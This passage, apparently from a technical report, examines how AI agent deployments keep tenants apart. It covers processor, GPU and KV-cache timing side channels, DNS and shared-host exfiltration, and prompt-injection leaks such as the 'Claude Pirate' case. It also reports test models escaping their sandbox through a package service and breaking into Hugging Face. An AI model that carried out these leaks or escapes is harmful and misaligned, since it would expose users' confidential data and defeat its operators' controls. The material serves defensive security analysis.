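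Tenants on one processor can measure each other in similar ways. The processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory, so the time a read takes shows whether the data was already there. The processor also guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. A component called the branch predictor makes these guesses from what happened before. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in 2018, uses those traces:

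1. The attacker runs code that trains the branch predictor to guess wrongly in the victim's program.
2. The victim's program reaches that point, and the processor starts down the wrong path and reads a secret byte.
3. Still on the wrong path, the processor uses the byte's value to choose which of 256 memory locations to load into the cache.
4. The processor notices the error and discards the results, but the location stays in the cache.
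5. The attacker works out from timing which location it was, and so learns the byte.

The second page table does not prevent this, because the victim's program is reading memory that it has every right to read.

A related family of attacks, microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), collects data that has just passed through small buffers inside a processor core. Many processors use simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets each core run two threads at once, and both threads use the same buffers. Turning SMT off stops many MDS attacks but, according to Weissman and colleagues, can reduce a processor's computing power by up to 30 percent.

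### Firecracker in 2023 and QEMU in 2025

AWS had said that Firecracker, combined with up-to-date host defences, would protect against attacks of this kind. Weissman and colleagues tested this by running published demonstration attacks between Firecracker microVMs on a server with an Intel Skylake processor, already an old design. They found that Firecracker itself added almost no protection and relied on the kernels and microcode for defence.

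One MDS attack, a variant of Medusa, worked between microVMs but not between ordinary programs on the host. Weissman and colleagues think the difference probably comes from how virtual machines translate memory addresses. Turning off SMT did not stop the attack. A Linux setting that clears the buffers did, but only when enabled on the host, and AWS's recommendations for Firecracker did not mention it. Most versions of Linux turn it on by default, so operators who kept the defaults would have been protected. A Spectre variant was harder to stop, and leaked data between two microVMs that took turns on the same core even with AWS's recommended defences in place.

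These were laboratory results. The victims were demonstration programs, and for the Spectre tests the researchers turned off memory address randomisation, which made the attack easier. They also kept an older microcode version because a newer one would have disabled a processor feature that some of the attacks need. AWS told them that additional measures protected its own services, but agreed that Firecracker cannot provide this protection alone and planned to update its recommendations.

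Weissman and colleagues also describe failures in the defences. Intel's first microcode fix for MDS overwrote the buffers to clear them, but on some Skylake processors it filled them with old data that could also be sensitive. Google found that a version of Linux disabled one Spectre defence whenever another was on. Weissman and colleagues found the same code in the kernel they had tested and suspect it explains one of the leaks they observed.

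In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack with fewer artificial conditions. *VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026) describes how they attacked an unmodified copy of QEMU on the host from inside a guest. Kaspersky explains that earlier work on attacking virtualised systems had assumed the attacker already had malware on the host, in which case the provider's security has already failed.

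Processor makers had already stopped guests from steering the branch predictor while the host's kernel was running, but a VMM runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel, and these defences did not fully cover such programs. According to the paper's abstract, which Semiconductor Engineering published, the problem affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and Intel's Coffee Lake. SecurityWeek reports that gaps in Intel's newer defences could also expose recent Intel processors to a related attack.

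On a Zen 4 processor, the attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second and took 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes) to find and extract a disk-encryption key. Reading a 32-byte key takes one second at that rate, so the attack must have spent most of its time finding the key. Reading a gigabyte would take about a year, so the attack is better suited to stealing keys and passwords than to copying a law firm's archive.

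The attack reads the VMM's memory, and each virtual machine normally has its own VMM process. An attacker at Birch would therefore get whatever secrets the provider keeps in the process that runs Birch's virtual machine, but not Ashdown's documents directly. Those secrets endanger Ashdown only if they also give access to something of Ashdown's. Graf and colleagues demonstrated the attack on QEMU, but Firecracker also runs as an ordinary program on top of KVM, so Firecracker hosts probably need the same fix.

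The fix is to clear the branch predictor after an exit, before the VMM runs again. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown at about 1 percent. It is this low partly because KVM handles many exits without involving the VMM, so a guest that constantly uses emulated devices should slow down more. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing defences can stop the attack on its processors and that Linux has fixes available. Operators can turn the Linux fix off, as a patch on the Linux kernel mailing list documents, and a tenant cannot easily check from inside a guest whether it is on.

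### What providers do about shared hardware

Removing devices from a virtual machine gives a guest less software to search for flaws, but it doesn't protect the caches and predictors that tenants share. To protect those, providers can patch the kernel and microcode, clear leftover state between tenants, or stop tenants from sharing hardware.

On EC2, AWS mostly avoids sharing cores between customers. A virtual machine with fixed performance keeps its cores for as long as it runs, so other customers never use those cores' threads or, with one older exception, their first two levels of cache. Some sizes may still share the last-level cache, which is larger and serves several cores. EC2 also offers cheaper "burstable" virtual machines, which can take turns on a core, and AWS says its hypervisor clears all state left by one before the next runs. AWS points out that most processor attacks so far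 have needed SMT or frequent switching between programs on a core.

Giving each tenant its own cores is harder for services that run many short tasks. According to Weissman and colleagues, AWS turns SMT off for Lambda, but tenants there still take turns on the same cores. Providers have the same reason to share cores among agent sessions, which spend much of their time waiting for the model. A host with 100 cores could run only 100 sessions if each had its own core, but might fit 1,000 if they took turns.

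Core scheduling is a compromise that lets the operator leave SMT on. The operator labels groups of processes that may share a core, and Linux runs two threads on a core at the same time only if both belong to the same group. If all of Ashdown's microVMs have one label and all of Birch's another, the two firms never use a core simultaneously. They can still use it one after the other, so the host also has to clear the buffers and predictors in between.

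Customers can also pay AWS for a dedicated host, which runs no other customer's virtual machines. This would keep other AWS customers off the document agent's hardware, but it would not separate the two law firms, because AWS treats their supplier as one customer. EC2's dedicated cores would not separate the firms either if the supplier ran both firms' microVMs inside one EC2 virtual machine. The supplier would then have to manage the cores within that machine. To keep Ashdown and Birch on entirely separate hardware, the supplier would need a host for each firm, which would bring back most of the cost of a dedicated deployment.

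### What the Nitro Isolation Engine proves

Testing a hypervisor can show that it handled particular requests correctly, while formal verification proves mathematically that a program behaves as specified for every possible input. In December 2025, AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a formally verified component for EC2, and has since deployed it on all EC2 virtual machines that use its Graviton5 processor.

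The engine is a small program beneath AWS's existing hypervisor. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) explains that it controls the second page tables. The older hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when they run, but it no longer has direct access to guests. If a bug caused it to request that the engine add one of Ashdown's memory pages to Birch's table, the engine should refuse. A flaw in the scheduling code or a device driver should therefore no longer expose customers' data, and AWS has much less code to verify.

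Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes the proofs, which people wrote and the program Isabelle/HOL checked. One set of proofs shows that each verified operation does exactly what its specification requires, always finishes and never corrupts memory. For example, a guest's virtual processor that tries to turn itself on must already be on, so the engine has to return a particular error and change nothing else.

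Another set concerns confidentiality. Imagine two copies of a server that differ only in Ashdown's private memory, where the draft contract gives a price of $200 million in one and $250 million in the other. Write *s* ≈ *t* if an observer, such as Birch's guest, cannot distinguish state *s* from state *t*. The proof shows that for every operation it covers:

*s* ≈ *t* implies step(*s*) ≈ step(*t*)

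The observer therefore still cannot distinguish the two copies after the operation, and has learned nothing about the price. Because this holds for each operation, it also holds for any sequence of them. The proof excludes information that a guest is permitted to release. A separate proof of integrity shows that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of another unchanged.

Saidi, an AWS engineer, says in the announcement *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the verification covers the main operations for starting, running and stopping a virtual machine. Becker, Chong and colleagues, who worked on the proofs, say it also covers power management and part of the handling of failed memory accesses. They have not yet verified the management of PCI devices, a common type of hardware attached to a computer, or the virtual interrupt controller, which tells a guest that a device needs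 attention. Those gaps matter because devices give a hostile guest many of its opportunities to send malformed input. The proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 by the time of Becker and colleagues' talk in 2026.

The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. According to the University of Washington's *Isabelle/HOL*, a reprint of an Amazon article, the proofs rest on a specification of the Graviton5 processor's architecture. Such specifications normally describe the results of instructions, not how long they take or what they leave in a cache. If this one does the same, an attack like VMScape could succeed without contradicting any theorem, and AWS still needs dedicated cores to prevent it.

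Experience with seL4, a small operating-system kernel also verified with Isabelle/HOL, suggests that such proofs are worth the effort. Its developers have observed no bugs in the verified code, though they still test the rest. AWS calls its own system the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but Columbia Engineering made a similar claim in 2021 for SeKVM, a verified version of KVM. Amazon Science's narrower claim, that AWS was the first to deploy such a hypervisor in a commercial cloud, is safer. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. This inspection will be important because Isabelle/HOL can check that a proof is valid, but people have to judge whether the specification describes the isolation customers need.

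The proofs apply to EC2 virtual machines on Graviton5 but not to Firecracker or KVM, which are different programs. To benefit from the proofs, the document agent's operator would have to run Ashdown's and Birch's sessions in separate EC2 virtual machines on that processor.

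## GPUs and model servers shared between tenants

An agent's virtual machine usually contains no model. The harness sends each prompt over a network to an inference service, which runs the model on GPUs. Many tenants share these GPUs because a single agent would leave them idle most of the time. Anthropic describes this arrangement for its coding agent, Claude Code. Whichever infrastructure serves the model keeps Claude Code's processed prompts in a cache.

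When the associate at Ashdown asks for her comparison, the draft contract and the passages from past deals therefore leave her microVM. The GPU that processes them may also be processing Birch's documents in the same fraction of a second, and the microVM cannot protect them there.

### Dividing a GPU between tenants

With passthrough, the hypervisor gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine, whose own driver controls it directly. A GPU can read and write the host's main memory without going through the processor, so the second page table does not restrict it. A separate part of the host, the IOMMU, translates the GPU's addresses and limits it to that virtual machine's memory. No other tenant uses the GPU while it is assigned, but the provider has to clear the GPU's memory before the next customer gets it, and each customer pays for the whole device even when it is idle.

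Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, divides one device into up to seven instances. Each instance has its own processors and, according to NVIDIA, its own path through the memory system, including separate cache banks and memory controllers, so a tenant that saturates its share of the memory should not slow down the others.

With time-slicing, tenants take turns on all of the GPU's processors. NVIDIA's comparison for the A100, a GPU from 2020, lists up to ten time-sliced virtual GPUs, each with its own address space. Kubernetes can also time-slice a GPU between ordinary containers, but no container gets a fixed share of the memory.

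| Method | Memory | Caches | Bandwidth | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passthrough | Whole device for one tenant | Whole device for one tenant | Whole device for one tenant | Other tenants use other GPUs |
| MIG | Separate share for each instance | Separate banks of the level-2 cache | Separate memory controllers | A crash stays within one instance |
| Time-sliced virtual GPU | Separate address spaces | Tenants use the same caches in turn | Tenants use the same bandwidth in turn | Contained, though NVIDIA rates MIG higher |

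These methods matter most when tenants run their own programs on a GPU, such as when an agent's sandbox includes one for data analysis. Ashdown and Birch only send text to a model server, so neither firm can run code on the server's GPU. But if the provider rents out part of that GPU to someone else, a flaw in the separation could expose both firms.

### Flaws in GPUs and their software

GPU programs keep intermediate results in a small, fast area called local memory. Some GPUs did not clear it between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that an attacker could use this to recover a language model's responses to another user of the same GPU. The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. NVIDIA's products at the time did not have it, although earlier academic work had found similar leaks in NVIDIA GPUs, even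 between virtual machines. Manufacturers have released updates and newer chips that clear local memory before another program can read it.

The security firm Wiz found that a malicious container could gain full control of the host through a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266. Many AI services depend on the toolkit, which gives containers access to a GPU. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10. On a host where only containers separate tenants, an attacker who exploited this flaw could reach all of them, even if the GPU kept their memory separate. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) lists toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 as affected and 1.17.8 as fixed. In July 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*. The damage is smaller if each tenant has a virtual machine with its own GPU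 and its own copy of the toolkit.

Rowhammer attacks read some rows of a memory chip so often that bits can change in neighbouring rows, including rows that belong to someone else. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended the attack to NVIDIA GPUs. After 30 hours of hammering per memory bank, the researchers had changed eight bits on an A6000, a workstation card that some clouds also offer, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. A changed bit could corrupt a model that every tenant uses, though it does not reveal a document. All eight changes were single-bit errors, which error-correcting memory can repair, so the usual defence is to turn error correction on. *GPUThor* (2026) presents a stronger version of the attack, aimed at GPUs that already use error correction.

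### Batches and the key-value cache

A model server handles a request in two stages. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token, a word or part of a word. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Each decoding step reads the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, from the GPU's memory. This takes about as long for one request as for several, so the server groups requests into a batch. With continuous batching, requests can join or leave the batch after every step, and a request from Ashdown may join a batch that already includes one from Birch.

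The model calculates two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and uses them to refer back to that token later. The server stores them in a key-value cache so that it does not have to process the whole text again for each new token. vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, divides this cache into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and keeps a table of which blocks belong to each request.

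The table resembles a page table, but no processor checks it against a second table that the server cannot change. One program handles all the requests and can access every block. If a bug put one of Ashdown's blocks in the table for Birch's request, the model could use Ashdown's contract in its answer to Birch, and no hypervisor would detect the error.

### How a fast response reveals another tenant's text

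Many prompts begin with the same text, so servers also reuse cached blocks between requests. This is called prefix caching. The keys and values of a token depend on all the tokens before it, so a block is reusable only if everything up to and including it is identical. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how the server checks this with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. Write *t*₀, *t*₁ and so on for the tokens in each block, and *H* for the hash function. Then, leaving out some details:

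*h*₀ = *H*(*t*₀), and *h*ⱼ = *H*(*h*ⱼ₋₁, *t*ⱼ) for every later block

Each hash includes the previous one, so the first difference between two prompts changes every hash after it. None of the hashes depends on who sent the prompt.

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured how much time caching saves for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100. With a 2,119-token prompt, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds if the prompt was new and 32.8 milliseconds if it was in the cache.

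Suppose a partner at Birch fears that a confidential side letter of 2,119 tokens, about 1,600 words, has leaked to Ashdown. Suppose also that the document agent puts the letter at the start of its prompt, shares its cache between tenants and runs on the server that Addagada measured.

1. An associate at Ashdown, who does have the letter, asks the agent about it. The server processes all 2,119 tokens in 149.6 milliseconds and keeps the 132 full blocks.
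2. A few minutes later, the partner at Birch uploads the same letter and times the start of the response.
3. The hashes match, the server reuses the blocks, and the first token arrives after 32.8 milliseconds.
4. The partner uploads an unrelated text of the same length, and this takes about 150 milliseconds.

If nobody at Birch has used the letter recently, the difference of 117 milliseconds shows that another customer has. The partner sees none of Ashdown's text, but knowing whether another customer has used the letter may still be valuable in a dispute over a leak.

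The partner gets only one clean attempt, because uploading the letter also puts it in the cache. Other delays vary too. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, a cut-off halfway between the two times gives the wrong answer in about 3 percent of cases. With a standard deviation of 150 milliseconds, it is wrong in about 35 percent.

In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured this variation on a live vLLM server with real users. The average saving was 0.78 times the standard deviation, which corresponds to the 35 percent case. When two simulated clients added continuous traffic, the ratio fell to 0.21, at which point a single measurement would be little better than guessing. On a different two-GPU set-up, the ratio fell from 3.4 to 0.5. Abu Bakar does not present heavy traffic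 as a defence, and it would be a poor one because an attacker can wait until traffic is light.

Recovering text that the attacker does not already have is harder. Addagada's times for prompts of 1,447 and 2,119 tokens imply that each additional token takes about 0.07 milliseconds to process, so guessing one token correctly saves almost no time. On a server that matches only whole blocks of 16 tokens, the attacker would also have to guess all 16 at once, and Addagada puts the number of possibilities at about 10⁸³. But many business prompts are forms. If the attacker knows everything except an eight-digit account number, there are only 100 million possibilities, and a single request can check whether a particular number is in the cache. This check is easiest when the number comes early and a long stretch of known text follows it, because the server then skips processing all that text if the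 guess is correct.

In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) reproduced three published attacks in the laboratory, on a server that can match prompts token by token. One attack, which had to identify a hidden token from 467 candidates, succeeded 92 percent of the time with a model of 14 billion parameters but only 6 percent with one of 1.8 billion. This is because larger models take longer to process a prompt, so skipping that work saves more time. The test server handled one request at a time, which favours the attacker.

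### What audits of providers found

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95 percent from another. They compared response times for the second prompt with those for entirely new prompts. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of these shared a cache between all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate.

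At OpenAI and Azure, Gu and colleagues found caches shared between customers only in an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for searching. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's chat model each shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies had documented. A leak through an embedding model could still matter for the document agent because such models often index a firm's files.

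Gu and colleagues also tried to extract unknown prompts but failed in practice because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. They reported their findings to the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

A model provider that separates its customer organisations may still not separate the law firms, because their supplier probably counts as one customer, as it does at AWS. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, found this problem at OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its users' requests to many model providers. In tests from November and December 2025, OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks all kept accounts apart when Fahey sent requests to them directly. When two users went through OpenRouter, which used its own credentials for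 both, all three providers reused one user's cached text for the other. The reuse rate was 100 percent at Groq and 4.8 percent at OpenAI. Users were isolated again when they supplied their own keys for the provider.

Responses from Groq and OpenAI included the number of tokens that came from the cache, so Fahey did not need to time them. An operator that passes this number on to its users gives them a more reliable signal than timing does.

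Providers still differ in how finely they separate prompt caches. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101*, only members of the same organisation can share a cache. Anthropic used the same limit in 2025, but Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, an unofficial guide, reports that Anthropic's own service now separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. It also reports that Amazon Bedrock separates them only by organisation. If that is right, the operator could give each law firm its own workspace on Anthropic's service but would need separate organisations on Bedrock.

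### Separate caches and what they cost

An operator that runs its own model server can make the cache depend on the tenant. vLLM accepts a cache salt with each request, an extra value that it includes in the first hash:

*h*₀ = *H*(salt, *t*₀)

Every later hash depends on the first, so a different salt changes all of them. If Ashdown and Birch have different salts, none of the side letter's 132 blocks match, and the partner at Birch waits about 150 milliseconds whether or not Ashdown has sent the letter. Addagada measured 1.3 microseconds for calculating a salt from a secret key and the tenant's identity. Addagada tested the defence only in simulation, but the argument for it depends on the hash function, not the simulation.

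The salt is optional, and vLLM cannot check which tenant sent a request. The operator's software has to set the salt from the tenant's verified identity and must not let a program in the sandbox choose it. One salt per firm also does not protect the ethical wall, because a lawyer whom Ashdown has screened from the sale could time a response to find out whether her colleagues had been working on a particular document. Gu and colleagues conclude that only a separate cache for each user removes this kind of leak completely. A salt for each matter might be enough for a law firm, though, and would let the lawyers on that matter share a cache.

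Salting prevents tenants from reusing each other's cached work. Yan and Zhang's measurements show that this hurts performance when tenants' prompts have much in common, contrary to the vLLM project's claim that salting protects tenants without compromising performance. Separate caches raised the median time to the first token by 44 to 46 percent on their 14-billion-parameter model. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a server with separate caches reached its limit at about 14 requests per second, while one with a shared cache could handle about 1.6 times as many.

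Giving each tenant a separate salt probably slows long agent sessions less. Each call to the model repeats the conversation so far and adds a little, so most of the reusable text comes from the same session and can still be reused. If both firms' prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions, processing them separately for Ashdown at 0.07 milliseconds per token adds about 140 milliseconds to the first call, and later calls reuse the result. The server also has to store a copy for every active tenant, which leaves less room for other text.

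Turning caching off altogether would be far more expensive. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* estimates that caching reduces the time to the first token by up to 80 percent and the cost of input by up to 90 percent. A Claude Code developer quoted by Willison (2026) says caching makes long-running agents feasible.

Addagada proposes keeping more of the reuse by adding the salt only where the tenants' prompts begin to differ. The common instructions would stay in a shared cache, which would reveal nothing about either firm because every tenant sends them. For a prompt with 2,000 common tokens and 119 private ones, Addagada estimates a response time of 41 milliseconds, which keeps 93 percent of the saving. Nobody has yet measured this on a real server, and vLLM can currently apply the salt only at the beginning of a prompt.

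Yan and Zhang's own system, Mirage, keeps the whole cache shared and hides the time saved. It counts how many different continuations of a sensitive text each user tries, and after too many, it delays responses until they look like responses to new prompts. In their tests, this cut the success rate of all three attacks to 0.4 percent or less, while an ordinary first request took 150 milliseconds, about as long as without the defence. But by default Mirage doesn't delay the first attempt, and the partner at Birch needs only one. The operator can change this setting, but then every sensitive request takes about 417 milliseconds. Separate caches are safer for law firms on opposite sides of a deal.

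Some products put a semantic cache in front of the model to store finished answers. When a new question is similar enough to an old one, the cache returns the old answer without calling the model. This matching uses no hash that the operator could salt, so each tenant needs a separate store. Yan and Zhang found that, in at least 96 percent of trials, an attacker could tell from timing alone which of ten medical topics someone had asked about. A shared store could cause a worse leak between law firms, because a question from Birch could return an answer that the model had written for Ashdown.

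## Private networks and outbound traffic

The harness and every other program in the same microVM can reach the model server, the storage bucket and any databases over a network. Cloud providers let each customer set up a private network for this traffic. Operators want it to keep other tenants from reaching the workload and to stop the workload from sending data where it shouldn't go. Private networks are good at keeping other tenants out, but controlling outgoing traffic, or egress, is much harder with an agent, which needs outside software, web pages and a model to do its job.

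### How an operator gets its own network

*Controlling access from VPC endpoints with bucket policies* describes AWS's private network, the virtual private cloud (VPC), as a virtual network that the customer defines. The customer picks a range of private addresses, such as the 65,536 addresses from 10.0.0.0 to 10.0.255.255. Another customer can use the same range at the same time, because the provider's equipment wraps each packet in an outer one that identifies the virtual network, and delivers it only within that network. A guest cannot change this identifier, just as it cannot change the second page table.

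The customer divides the network's address range into subnets, each with a route table that determines where packets go next. A workload joins a subnet through a network interface, a virtual network card with a private address. AgentCore creates these interfaces in the operator's VPC, according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*. The operator attaches security groups, which are lists of permitted connections, to the interfaces.

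Agents with the same subnets and security groups share these interfaces. Ashdown and Birch use the same deployment of the document agent, so their sessions share them too, and the network address does not identify which firm is connecting to a database. The VPC separates the operator from AWS's other customers, but not the two law firms from each other.

### One packet to a database and one to the internet

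Suppose the agent's interface has the address 10.0.1.20, and a database of past deals is at 10.0.2.15. A program in Ashdown's microVM looks up a deal:

1. The program asks for the address that belongs to the database's name. The question goes to the network's resolver, which AWS places at the start of the address range plus two, here 10.0.0.2. The resolver answers 10.0.2.15.
2. The program sends a packet to 10.0.2.15 on port 3306, the usual one for MySQL databases. The agent's security group permits outgoing connections to the database on that port.
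3. The destination is inside the VPC's range, so the route table keeps the packet inside the VPC.
4. The database's security group accepts connections on port 3306 from the agent's security group, and the packet arrives. Security groups remember connections, so the reply needs no rule of its own.

The packet never touches the internet, and an outsider has no route to the database.

The agent next opens a public company register to check who owns the seller:

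1. The resolver returns the register's public address.
2. That address is outside the VPC's range, so the route table sends the packet along its default route, to a network address translation (NAT) gateway in another subnet.
3. The NAT gateway replaces 10.0.1.20, which has no meaning on the internet, with its own address and records the connection. An internet gateway then passes the packet on to the internet.
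4. The reply comes back to the NAT gateway, which looks up the connection and forwards the reply to 10.0.1.20. If an outsider sends a packet that belongs to no recorded connection, the gateway drops it.

If an operator leaves out the NAT gateway, packets bound for the internet have no route out of the private network. An AgentCore agent starts out this way when the operator connects it to a VPC. By default, an AgentCore agent isn't connected to a VPC and sends and receives its traffic over the public internet.

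### Keeping other tenants out

The database is unreachable from outside, but the agent may still be reachable. AWS's *Network connectivity patterns for agents deployed on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* warns that an agent keeps its public address for incoming requests even after the operator connects it to a VPC. Callers must still authenticate. The operator can also attach a policy that makes AgentCore reject requests from outside a named VPC or address range before they reach the agent. This suits the document agent because the lawyers who use it log in to the operator's web application and never need to contact AgentCore directly.

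The web application can reach the agent through a private endpoint, which connects the operator's network to one AWS service. AWS creates a network interface for the endpoint in each subnet the operator chooses, and the traffic needs neither an internet gateway nor a NAT gateway. In AWS's strictest design, the VPC has no internet connection. Users reach the agent through one private endpoint, and the agent fetches its software and writes its logs through others.

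AWS says this design offers "complete isolation", which is fair for incoming traffic. But one of the endpoints leads to S3, AWS's storage service, which also holds many other customers' files.

### What an agent needs to reach

Unlike the developers of a payroll program, the developers of an agent usually can't list every machine it will contact. The agent may need an unanticipated package, a web page it has just found, and a response from the model at every step. AWS's browser tool for agents requires internet access. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* says that agents often have to call outside tools in normal operation, and recommends permitting the specific addresses they need rather than whole categories of sites.

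An agent that can only read web pages can still send data out, because it requests each page by sending an address, and an address can contain text. If the agent can open any page on the internet, it can send a sentence from the draft contract to the owner of any site. A prompt injection in a single document might be enough to make it do so.

Operators can reduce how much of the internet an agent needs. Model calls can go through a private endpoint, and AWS re:Post's *Restricting AWS service access with VPC endpoint policies* gives an endpoint policy that names the permitted models. Operators can also move the harness out of the sandbox, as Anthropic did, so that code written by the agent needs no connection to the model. They can run an internal service that fetches and stores packages, so that the sandbox contacts only that service. But whatever takes over a permitted service can reach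 everything that service can reach. OpenAI (2026) found this in July, when models under test got out through the package service, their only permitted connection, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Filtering by name

Operators restrict the remaining connections to an allowlist of permitted destinations. The allowlist's effectiveness depends on which part of a request the filter can read.

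| Filter | What it checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Security group | Address and port | Which of the sites at an address the request is for |
| DNS firewall | The name that a workload looks up | Connections to an address that the workload already knows |
| Domain filter | The server name at the start of an encrypted connection | The page, the account and the data |
| Decrypting firewall | The full web address and, if configured, the rest of the request | Traffic that it cannot decrypt |
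| Endpoint policy | The caller, the action and the bucket or other resource | Traffic that takes another route |

Domain filters are popular because they don't need to decrypt traffic. A program that opens an encrypted connection first sends the server's name in readable form, and AWS says its firewall can filter on this name. To check which page the program is requesting, a firewall has to decrypt the traffic, read it and encrypt it again for the destination. This gives the firewall access to every password and document that passes through, and it breaks programs that accept only the destination's own certificate. The *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, which GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, built for agents, offers both domain filtering and decryption.

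The operator also has to write the list of allowed names. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for coding agents, includes an observation mode that logs names missing from the list without blocking them. The operator can run this mode for a few weeks and then switch to enforcement. This works well for software that keeps contacting the same names, but an agent may need a new package the day after the switch. The operator then has to either let the task fail or add to the list.

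### Name resolution as a way out

A network with no route to the internet can still leak data through its DNS resolver. When a program looks up a name that the resolver does not know, the resolver queries the server responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner may run. An owner who runs the server can see the name, so a program can send data out by putting it in the name. Names can have at most about 250 characters, so copying a law firm's archive this way would take a very long time, but a password fits in a single query.

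AWS's *How to Get Started with Amazon Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall* states that security groups and AWS's network firewall do not block queries to the VPC's own resolver. To filter those queries, the operator needs the separate DNS firewall, which AWS recommends turning on in the first phase of securing outgoing traffic. It can refuse every name that is not on the allowlist. However, it covers only queries that go through AWS's resolver, so the operator also has to use the network firewall to filter queries to other resolvers. AWS's *How Resolver DNS Firewall works* adds that the DNS firewall filters only domain names, not other kinds of traffic such as web requests.

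AWS also sells a monitoring service that raises an alert when a machine appears to be sending data through DNS queries. An alert can limit the damage from a long leak, but something as short as a password may already have been sent before the alert arrives.

AWS had advertised the "Sandbox" network mode of AgentCore's Code Interpreter, a tool that runs code for agents, as completely isolated. In March, BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, reported that programs in this mode could still communicate with the outside through name resolution. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, AWS at first classed this as intended behaviour and changed its documentation instead of the product. The magazine also notes that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read every storage bucket in the operator's account, so an operator who kept that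 role risked leaking far more data.

Other researchers published similar findings on 7 April. The cloud engineer's blog haitmg.pl reports that AWS advised using a VPC with the DNS firewall. Later that month, BeyondTrust updated its report to say that AWS had taken further steps and that data could no longer leave this way. AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access", which includes S3. Operators who chose Sandbox mode for its original description got the isolation they expected only after outside researchers had tested it.

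### A permitted host that serves every customer

Even a perfectly enforced allowlist has a gap when a permitted host serves many customers. A storage service or an AI company's API uses the same domain name for all its customers, and the key in the request usually determines which account receives the data. A domain filter cannot see that key, so an attacker with an account on a permitted service can have data sent there. AWS claims that its firewall stops a manipulated agent because the attacker's destination is not on the allowlist, but that reasoning does not cover this case.

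*Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a case from October 2025. Anthropic had given network access to Claude's Code Interpreter, the sandbox in which Claude runs code for users. By default, the sandbox could reach only a short list of hosts. Most supplied software packages, but one served Anthropic's API, including its Files API for uploading documents. Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a document could cause Claude to send a user's private data to someone else's Anthropic account without the sandbox contacting an unapproved host. Each upload could hold up to 30 MB.

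Claude refused many of Rehberger's attempts because they looked suspicious, but he found a version that it accepted. Such refusals make a leak less likely, but a network rule would have blocked every attempt it covered, however the document was worded.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Rehberger argued that the default network settings were a security vulnerability because an adversary could exploit them. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope and attributed the closure to a process error. Its documentation had already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending information to third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

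That advice is hard to follow with an agent that works unattended for hours. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* adds that network access was on by default on certain plans, so some users would have been exposed without choosing it. In January 2026, PromptArmor, another security company, showed the same weakness in Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work that Anthropic had released two days before. PromptArmor said the original problem had been acknowledged but not fixed.

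Rehberger's proposed fix was to let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The network rule would then restrict traffic by account as well as by host.

### Naming the permitted bucket

AWS already offers a rule of this kind for S3. Suppose the document agent's operator keeps both firms' spreadsheets in a bucket called docagent-files. AWS's *Gateway endpoints for Amazon S3* explains how to connect a VPC to S3 without an internet connection, at no additional charge. The operator creates a gateway endpoint, and AWS adds a route table entry that sends S3 traffic through the endpoint.

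The endpoint's default policy allows everything. cloudonaut's *Does your VPC endpoint allow access to half of the Internet?* points out that this lets machines in the VPC reach any AWS customer's buckets. The operator therefore replaces the default with a policy that permits only listing, reading and writing in docagent-files.

Now suppose a hostile document induces Ashdown's agent to copy the draft contract into an attacker's bucket, using a key that the attacker supplied:

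1. The agent contacts S3, which is a permitted destination.
2. The attacker's key is valid, and the attacker's bucket accepts the upload. Without an endpoint policy, the contract would now be in the attacker's hands.
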